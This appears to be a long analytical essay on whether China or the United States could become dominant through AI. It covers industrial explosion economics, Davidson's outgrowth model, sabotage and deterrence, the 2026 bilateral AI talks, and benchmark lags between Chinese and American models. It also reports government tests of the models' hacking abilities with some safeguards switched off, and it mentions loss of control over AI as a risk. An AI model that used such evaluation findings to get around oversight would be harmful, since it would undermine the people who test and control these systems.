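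China starts with more factories, which has little to do with how its government works today. Its mix of industries is also closer to what a fast-growing automated economy would need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder shows that such an economy would consist largely of machinery, metals and other heavy industry, and that the United States has too many services and consumer goods. Binder told a reader that he had found no reliable Chinese data but would expect China to grow somewhat faster, because its production uses more labour. Electricity matters most, since *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

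China also saves and reinvests more than the United States. It has saved over 40% of its income for about two decades, while the United States saves less than 20%. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested everything would double about every 12 months, and one that reinvested half would double about every 20 months. After five years, the first would be 32 times its original size and the second 8 times. But China's advantage could disappear. Binder argues that countries reinvest little today because they would have no workers for the extra factories, and that competition would push them to reinvest most of their output once robots could do the work. Americans have accepted large sacrifices before, spending more than a third of the country's output on defence during the Second World War. China has also put much of its investment into apartments, which do not help to build robots.

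The third advantage is that Chinese builders face fewer legal obstacles. Binder's *Part 1* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, as an example of fast construction. Most factories take one to two years. Delay becomes more expensive as growth speeds up, because money tied up in a half-built factory produces nothing. If output elsewhere is doubling every ten months, it doubles more than twice during a two-year build.

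However, Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, presents yearly doubling as possible "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". If that is right, permits may slow the United States less than this argument assumes. American rules also differ from place to place, and Binder points out that if one state banned the robots, builders would go to states that allowed them, and those states would collect the profits. Congress could also change the rules, which would be easier than replacing a missing industrial base, and it would have a strong reason to do so if China was pulling ahead.

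Finally, an authoritarian government can direct land and labour. It can clear a site over residents' objections and order companies to put cameras on their workers. This would help most in the first stage, when output depends on people accepting constant instructions from AI. American unions and courts might resist that for years. Davidson and Hadshar say that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt, and that higher output might mean that people lose their freedom. But workers who obey may still work badly, and those who resent the system can feed it false information. The government can also order the wrong factories to be built. How much weight this fourth advantage deserves depends partly on whether autocracies have industrialised faster in the past.

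### What a head start is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that China has three times as many factories as the United States, and that each country's stock of factories starts to double at the same steady rate once it has AI that can run them. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so the United States would cancel China's head start if it got the AI 1.6 doubling times earlier. That is a lead of about 19 months if factories double every year, or about 3 months if they double every two months.

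| Doubling time in both countries | What a threefold head start is worth | Result if the US starts 6 months earlier | Result if the US starts 24 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 38 months | China 2.5 times larger | China 1.5 times larger |
| 12 months | 19 months | China 2.1 times larger | US 1.3 times larger |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | China 1.5 times larger | US 5.3 times larger |
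| 2 months | 3.2 months | US 2.7 times larger | US about 1,400 times larger |

The last two columns compare the countries from the moment China starts. After that, the ratio stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate.

If one country grows faster, the ratio between the two countries' stocks keeps changing. Suppose both start at the same time with equal stocks, and China's doubles every 12 months while permits lengthen America's doubling time from 12 months to 18. After six years, China's stock has grown 64-fold and America's 16-fold. If the United States instead gets the necessary AI two years before China, China still catches up six years after the American start, when both stocks have grown 16-fold, and then moves ahead. If China also began with three times America's stock, it would stay ahead throughout. A lasting difference in building speed therefore eventually outweighs any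 fixed lead, provided growth continues for long enough and the leader does not use its lead to stop the follower.

An industrial head start therefore beats an AI lead if the lead is short compared with the time factories take to double, or if the AI leader builds more slowly for years. The head start loses if industry grows very fast from the beginning. The best Chinese models seem to be several months behind, which would leave China comfortably ahead in this example with one-year doublings. With the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenario of tighter controls, either side could end up ahead.

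The gap between the best American and Chinese models would also matter less, because China would only need AI good enough to run factories. A model two years behind the best might be able to do that, as long as China had enough chips to run it.

### When compute is no longer scarce

Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology at Stanford, makes a version of this argument that does not depend on an industrial explosion. *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025) says that Chinese AI companies are close enough to follow the Americans to superintelligence, so the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Power would then depend on what each country does with AI. Wang thinks Americans may use it for more slide presentations and lawsuits, while China can use it to make more electronics, drones and munitions. China has also added far more generating capacity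 than the United States since 2000.

Wang thinks the party may be better at adoption too. He argues that Leninist systems exist to organise campaigns across a whole society, while American AI companies have barely planned for the legal changes that would let AI do the work of doctors and lawyers. He concludes that the United States should build more generating capacity and revive its manufacturing, and that "otherwise China might do better when compute is no longer the main bottleneck".

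But Wang does not say when that will be. He thought America's advantage in data centres might not last partly because Washington was letting China buy nearly the best chips, but Nvidia has since stopped selling AI chips there. He also names semiconductors as one of two fields in which China is substantially behind. His comparison with the bomb also has limits. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, notes that having the bomb first mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. Wang's argument works better if the two countries are at peace when superintelligence arrives.

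The robots would need chips. Binder's *Part 1* assumes that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion operations a second. A server with eight current AI chips does about 30 times that, and because it runs day and night, it could replace around 130 workers. Replacing 100 million workers would therefore take about six million chips. But the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so the number needed could be trivially small or far more than anyone can make.

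Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they would be a small share of what the economy had to build, though he admits he has not looked at them in detail and might be missing a bottleneck. One reader replied that extra spending may not speed up an industry this complicated, with long waits for equipment. This risk matters more for China than for the United States, because China has been cut off from the best chipmaking tools. If China can build robots for its factories but cannot make enough chips to run them, the American advantage in compute would continue into the industrial race.

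### Could better AI make up for fewer factories?

An American superintelligence might not need as many factories. It could design better robots or simpler ways of making them, or go straight to nanotechnology, and Davidson and Hadshar allow that growth could then be faster than they estimate. If the United States cut its doubling time to six months while China's stayed at twelve, it would make up a threefold deficit in 19 months, even without a head start.

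Part of the reply is that some research needs physical experiments, which need laboratories and equipment, so it might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun. China could also copy ideas by buying a better robot and taking it apart, or by stealing the plans for a factory. And much of the speed-up in Binder's *Part 3* comes from using cheap, short-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods, some of them taken from American input-output tables that go back to 1947. These changes require no invention, so China could make them with ordinary AGI.

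These advantages would not help China if a superintelligence found a radically better technology and kept it secret for a year or two. How likely that is depends on how much a very intelligent AI can work out without experiments, which nobody knows. This is the most serious problem for the case for China, because it would make existing factories irrelevant just when China was relying on them.

### Allied industry

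The United States also has allies with a lot of industry. Japan, Germany and South Korea make cars, machine tools and industrial robots, and Taiwan makes the chips. If their factories cut China's threefold advantage to 1.5 times, its head start would shrink from 19 months to 7, assuming one-year doublings.

Allied factories would count fully toward American strength only if the allies got American AI quickly and then built for a common purpose. Each ally has its own permitting rules and interests, and a country whose economy was about to grow many times over might not want to leave the important decisions to Washington. Some of these factories are also within range of Chinese missiles. Still, comparing China with the United States alone overstates China's position, because China has no partners with industry comparable to that of America's allies.

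### If growth never explodes

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that AI could be transformative but points out that earlier transformative technologies came without explosive growth.

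Binder replies that Acemoglu essentially froze AI at its 2023 level. Earlier technologies left some work that only people could do, so a shortage of workers continued to limit growth, which would not happen if robots could do everything. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right. Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it, because everyone else could move to that task.

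That assumes people can retrain and move, and that the remaining tasks do not depend on something else scarce, such as public consent. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can be used to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, but not whether anyone will automate it.

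If there is no explosion, industrial head starts last much longer. At 3% growth a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double, and a threefold advantage equals about 37 years of growth. China would keep its manufacturing lead well past the mid-2040s unless something other than AI eroded it. But China already has that lead and is not the dominant power, so AI would have to give it some further advantage. The argument that applies in this case is Wang's, in which AI makes Chinese factories somewhat more productive each year and the party pushes more of them to adopt it.

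## The case that leading in AI would not make any country dominant

China's lead in manufacturing has not made it the dominant power, and some analysts think a lead in AI would not make any country dominant either, because other countries would copy the leader's technology, sabotage it or band together against the leader. They reject the claim that the leading country could outgrow all the others combined.

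### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson argues for that claim in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Under ordinary exponential growth it could not, because countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth after AGI to be superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, as output pays for more AI and robots. His formula for a country's output is

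Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is its output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The formula implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 40 years the larger has an output of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller has 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the lead has grown from twofold to sixfold.

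| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth. Most of the divergence also comes very late. After 20 years the larger country has barely improved its relative position, and by year 49 its output is growing 100% a year. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, but he thinks doubling times of weeks are possible in the long run.

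### Trade and the one-half threshold

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so the economy that matters in the formula is a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried alone to outgrow the rest of the world, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

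Whether anyone is near that threshold depends on how one compares economies. The figures below are rounded from International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. "Allies" here means NATO, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Taiwan.

| | Share at market exchange rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17% | 20% |
| United States | 26% | 15% |
| United States and allies | Nearly 60% | Just over 40% |

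The United States and its allies have more than half of world output at market exchange rates but less than half at purchasing-power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere and so raises the share of countries where things are cheap. Davidson's statement that they already have over half is therefore true only at market rates. Neither measure is quite right for this purpose, because market rates are a better guide to who can afford imported chipmaking tools, while purchasing-power parity is a better guide to who can build power stations with local labour and steel.

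China is far from half on either measure. To get there, its output would have to grow four- to fivefold relative to the rest of the world's. If its factories doubled every year and the rest of the world stood still, that would take a little over two years, but the rest of the world would be unlikely to stand still for long. With milder growth, China would not reach half. RAND, an American research institute, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth. If China alone gained that much every year for twenty years, it would produce about a third of world output by the end.

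Davidson thinks that a leader in AI could produce more than half of world output, citing Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter, so its share could not rise eightfold, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, it would produce about 70% of the total. The same calculation gives China between 60% and 70%. I would not put much weight on this precedent, because Britain started very small and had a large world to buy raw materials from and sell cloth to, while a country that already produces a fifth of world output has less room to grow in this way.

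### Self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make its own advanced chips. Davidson is not convinced. If trade stopped and every country's output fell by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with output doubling every year or faster it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

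His example assumes that everyone suffers equally, which seems unlikely. China would lose access to chipmaking tools and the United States would lose access to Chinese minerals, and nobody knows which could replace its lost supplies first. The threat of such cutoffs is already part of their bargaining. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, just after Washington had tightened its chip rules.

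Technological diffusion is the objection Davidson finds strong. Other countries can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The leader would also find it hard to keep secrets. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing to answer a question, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

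The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. American AI companies would therefore compete to advise, say, German manufacturers, and the resulting robots would be in Germany and build the next generation there. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if it has a big lead in AI. To stop this, Washington would have to forbid some of the most profitable sales its companies had ever made, and it might lose the customers to Chinese AI. He concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks an American effort of this kind would most likely come from an alliance that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group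 that has seized power.

China might find it easier to keep transformative AI to itself. Its government can order companies not to sell it, and the factories that Chinese AI would work with are mostly in China already. But many Chinese companies now publish their models' weights, which spreads the technology very quickly. Beijing would have to reverse that and give up export markets that its manufacturers depend on.

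The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent it from splitting. The objection therefore has little force if China acts alone.

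The Forethought essay adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so no other country could ever catch up with one that claimed most of the rest. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system. Unless an industrial explosion came early, a country would not claim these resources until well after the mid-2040s.

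### Turning AGI into power

Davidson's model goes straight from AI to output. Jacob Stokes, in the August 2026 CNAS report that lists five channels from AGI to national power, argues that a country would have to work to turn AGI into power and might fail. He thinks all five channels have limits, though he describes his method as informed speculation.

- Economic growth depends on land, electricity and machinery as well as intelligence, and other countries can copy what works.
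- A country whose AI answered the world's questions could influence what people believe. But other governments can block it, as China blocks many foreign websites, or run an open-weight model of their own.
- New weapons have to go through design, testing and mass production, and soldiers have to learn to use them. Opponents adapt in the meantime.
- Loss of control over AI would probably hurt the leader first, because the leader would be running the most capable systems.
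- The political after-effects could go either way. Mass unemployment might paralyse one government while another handled it well and gained by comparison.

Given these limits, AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, but it still could. The first channel would be enough on its own if output doubled every year and the technology did not spread to other countries.

Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases could blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. A government cannot respond to a rival's lead, or exploit its own, without knowing that the lead exists. He recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. If the United States could do that, the period in which only China has AGI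 might be short.

### Ding's argument from industrial history

Jeffrey Ding, who doubts Anthropic's forecasts, argues from history that inventing a technology first matters less than people think. In Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he explained his theory that a great power rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, through its whole economy. Many scholars think instead that it rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

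Ding's main example is machine tools between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and made sophisticated tools. But American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries to make interchangeable parts, and this drove the productivity growth that made the United States the leading economic power. Ding attributes the difference largely to the training of engineers. Britain trained too few, while Germany trained many but taught them theory and gave them weak links to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act paid for a public university in every state, and within a few decades the number of universities had grown from fewer than 20 to more than 100, many of which taught engineering.

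Ding thinks China is badly placed to repeat this. In the interview he said that its government sets technical standards from above before it knows enough about the technology, which can lock in outdated methods and slow the technology's spread. His 2023 article *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at getting ordinary firms to use it. Dan Wang, by contrast, believes the party is unusually good at organising adoption.

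Ding said that general-purpose technologies may take four decades to raise national productivity growth. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had its breakthroughs in the 2010s, so on that timeline the effect would come in the 2050s, too late to make any country dominant by the mid-2040s.

One reply is that invention and adoption are hard to separate. Another RAND report models a leader and a follower in AGI. In that simulation, better technology makes wider use easier, the leader learns from wider use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. A country that leads in AI models could therefore come to lead in adoption too, although hardware limits in the simulation can hold back deployment.

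I think a more damaging reply is that Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install. Britain fell behind because it lacked engineers, and AGI would do engineers' work. If a company can run a thousand AI engineers for the price of the electricity, widespread adoption might take years instead of decades, though laws, habits and old equipment would still slow it down. Ding's four decades seem a reasonable guess if AI remains a tool, but too long if it can do nearly all cognitive work.

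His theory also supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. The United States became the leading economic power by adopting machine tools, so he is disputing which kind of lead matters, and China could rise in the same way if it adopted AI better than anyone else. Turning wealth into political power would probably take a while. The American economy was the world's largest by the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States did not set terms for the other great powers until the 1940s.

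### What a lead would have to do against nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence would be the obstacle if a country leading in AI tried to shorten that delay by force. Each of the largest nuclear powers can lose most of its arsenal in a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities with the rest.

To escape nuclear retaliation, China would have to find and destroy American silos, bombers and submarines almost simultaneously, then shoot down any warheads launched by those that survived. The United States has about 1,700 deployed warheads. If a Chinese attack destroyed 95% of them and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, eight or nine would still arrive. If both figures were 99%, there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one warhead got through. China could not rehearse the attack, and the United States could respond to better defences by building more missiles or by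 preparing to launch them on warning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, expects AI to overcome all these obstacles. Superintelligence might produce impenetrable missile defences, and robot factories might build millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances. He also expects the leader's economy to leave the others far behind "within at most a decade".

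If building millions of interceptors took a decade, a rival that could watch the production would have years to steal the designs, build its own or threaten war while it still could. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if the breakthrough is sudden and secret, such as a way to track every submarine at sea. Specialists disagree about how likely that kind of breakthrough is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons into more hands. If AGI mainly spread such weapons, even a large lead would not make the leader safe.

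Nuclear deterrence is a very strong argument against world domination but a much weaker one against dominance, because a dominant power does not need to disarm its rivals. Russia inherited thousands of warheads in 1991, but it could not stop NATO from bombing Serbia in 1999 or from admitting three former Soviet republics in 2004. Its nuclear weapons protected it from invasion but did little for its wider influence. A China with several times America's economic output might decide the terms of trade, control the seas around Taiwan and pull American allies away one by one, without giving the United States a reason to start a nuclear war.

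### Sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it became dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat already exists and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction". Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

The idea is that a state close to superintelligence would endanger every other state's survival, so the others would sabotage its project. They could start with spies and with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs. If that failed, they could attack power supplies and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should make an open bid for a monopoly. The proposal borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas here rivals would have to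 act before the leader had done anything to them.

Critics of deterrence by threat of sabotage, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that states can tell how close a rival is to transformative AI, or that sabotage would reliably stop it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so a state could attack too early and look like an unprovoked aggressor, or wait until an attack would achieve nothing. Developers can also protect themselves by spreading training over many sites or keeping copies of the weights somewhere safe. And bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

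CNAS (2025) describes proposals ranging from a state-run "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military pre-emption. It recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Stokes is more willing to consider intervention, and wants Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI.

Sabotage would work better against an American-style lead in AI models, which depends on a few very large data centres, than against a Chinese-style lead in industry. If China became dominant by building faster than everyone else, its lead would depend on thousands of factories and power stations. Rivals could not stop it with a computer virus, and destroying enough of those sites to matter would mean a full-scale war.

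### Coalitions

A coalition could keep China from becoming dominant if the United States and its allies held together. Their combined output today is two to three and a half times China's, depending on the measure. If China doubled its output relative to theirs, it would still produce less than they do at market exchange rates, and about as much at purchasing-power parity.

But a coalition would have to give up a lot of money. If China had the best robots, each ally would gain by buying them and would hope that the others refused. The diffusion of technology that helps followers catch up would then also make them depend on the leader. Smaller states might decide that resistance was hopeless and join the stronger side. Much would depend on how frightening China seemed, because allies are more likely to accept the costs if they expect a dominant China to interfere in their politics.

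War might be most likely while the outcome was still undecided. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) proposes studying AI through power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. The theory attributes national power to population, economic output and political capacity, and predicts that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. China would have to reach that point to become dominant, and a war could leave neither country dominant.

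### Negotiation and the US–China talks

The two governments could also agree to limit the contest. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes the idea of an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, because ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

Official talks have been much more modest. At the first US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the meeting a failure, rejects trading chips for safety promises, and thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

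Talks then stopped for two years. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first session in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the White House account on both points and says the next round will be in November. However, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

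The incident channel could be useful if sabotage becomes common. When a data centre fails, its owner will want to know whether a rival attacked it, and a quick answer might prevent retaliation.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China objected, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Around the same time, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States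 opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that this had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead. No written statement from the summit includes the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By 28 November neither government had explained how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had promised one for November.

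The presidents may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have discussed accidents and human control, which both countries can support without giving anything up. An agreement would affect which country became dominant only if it limited how much compute, or how many weapons and robots, each side could build, and let each side check the other's compliance. They have not announced any such limits or checks.

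## How far Chinese models trail, and whether Beijing seeks AGI

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models on general release. Published estimates range from about five weeks to eleven months. They differ because they are based on tests of different skills, and because some measure the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched, while others predict how long China will need to match today's best American model.

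### Counting the months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into a single capability index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch calculates the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese model so far and counting the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that model. It treats scores within one point as equal.

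This rule gives a low figure when a Chinese model scores between two American ones. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in a newer table from Epoch AI. The best American score stayed at about 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. By the rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, but it was only slightly better than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old by then.

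The same table covers open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. An earlier edition from Epoch AI reported a lag of three months and about 7 points, so the gap shows no sign of narrowing. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The counting rule probably explains part of the difference between the four-month and seven-month figures.

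### What a preference vote misses

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had nearly closed it. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

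The 2.7% gap means very little because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference in points between two players matters. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The American model's 39-point lead means voters prefer it about 56% of the time.

Voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller, cheaper version, about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The two models are more than 4 points apart on the capability index, or roughly four months of progress. Voters can only judge answers to the questions they think to ask, and both models answer most everyday questions well. Few voters will check whether a long program works or a proof is correct. Writing such programs and proofs matters much more for the balance of power, especially if AI is going to do AI research.

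Some accounts compare the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those older figures are differences in benchmark scores, a different measure, so the comparison cannot show a trend. MeriTalk also repeats Stanford's finding that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The State of AI Report found that no Chinese model had taken first place on Arena and held it, which is consistent with Stanford's finding if the Chinese leads were brief.

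### What the government tests found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

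The separate results show why a choice of benchmark can decide the answer:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025, public) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

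On the first two tests, every model is close to the maximum, so the scores no longer separate them. Developers can also practise on public tests, or train on the questions by accident. On the unpublished test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. One test of one skill is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on it.

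On 16 July, Moonshot announced a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which models had to write attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

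The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed every step in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models are able to do, not what customers can get from them. The tests cover only hacking, and the overall estimate for Kimi K3 uses only the first one.

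In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated several lags in general ability for one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or software tool use, and none tested hacking or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

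| Estimate | Chinese model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | Capability index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Capability index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | A future model | Time to match Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 months |

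The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58% of its weight to tool use and short programming tasks. It is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, and Kimi K3 was close in that respect. The capability index is a better guide to whether China could keep up in an intelligence explosion, because it gives more weight to hard problems.

### American models that few people can use

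Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Dating the model from its announcement therefore understates the American lead by six weeks. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the true gap.

Holding back a model affects only some measures of China's lag. Counting back from Kimi K3 to when American models first reached its level gives the same answer with or without Mythos Preview, because older American models had already passed that level. But in rankings such as Arena's, leaving out the strongest American model makes the second-best look like the best America can do. Holding back a model also matters for the race itself, because companies can use their strongest models for research before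 outsiders see them.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, put China's usual lag at around eight months and expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. The analyst's trend lines gave dates between late December 2026 and March 2027, so these estimates can soon be tested.

### Why the gap is smaller than the difference in compute

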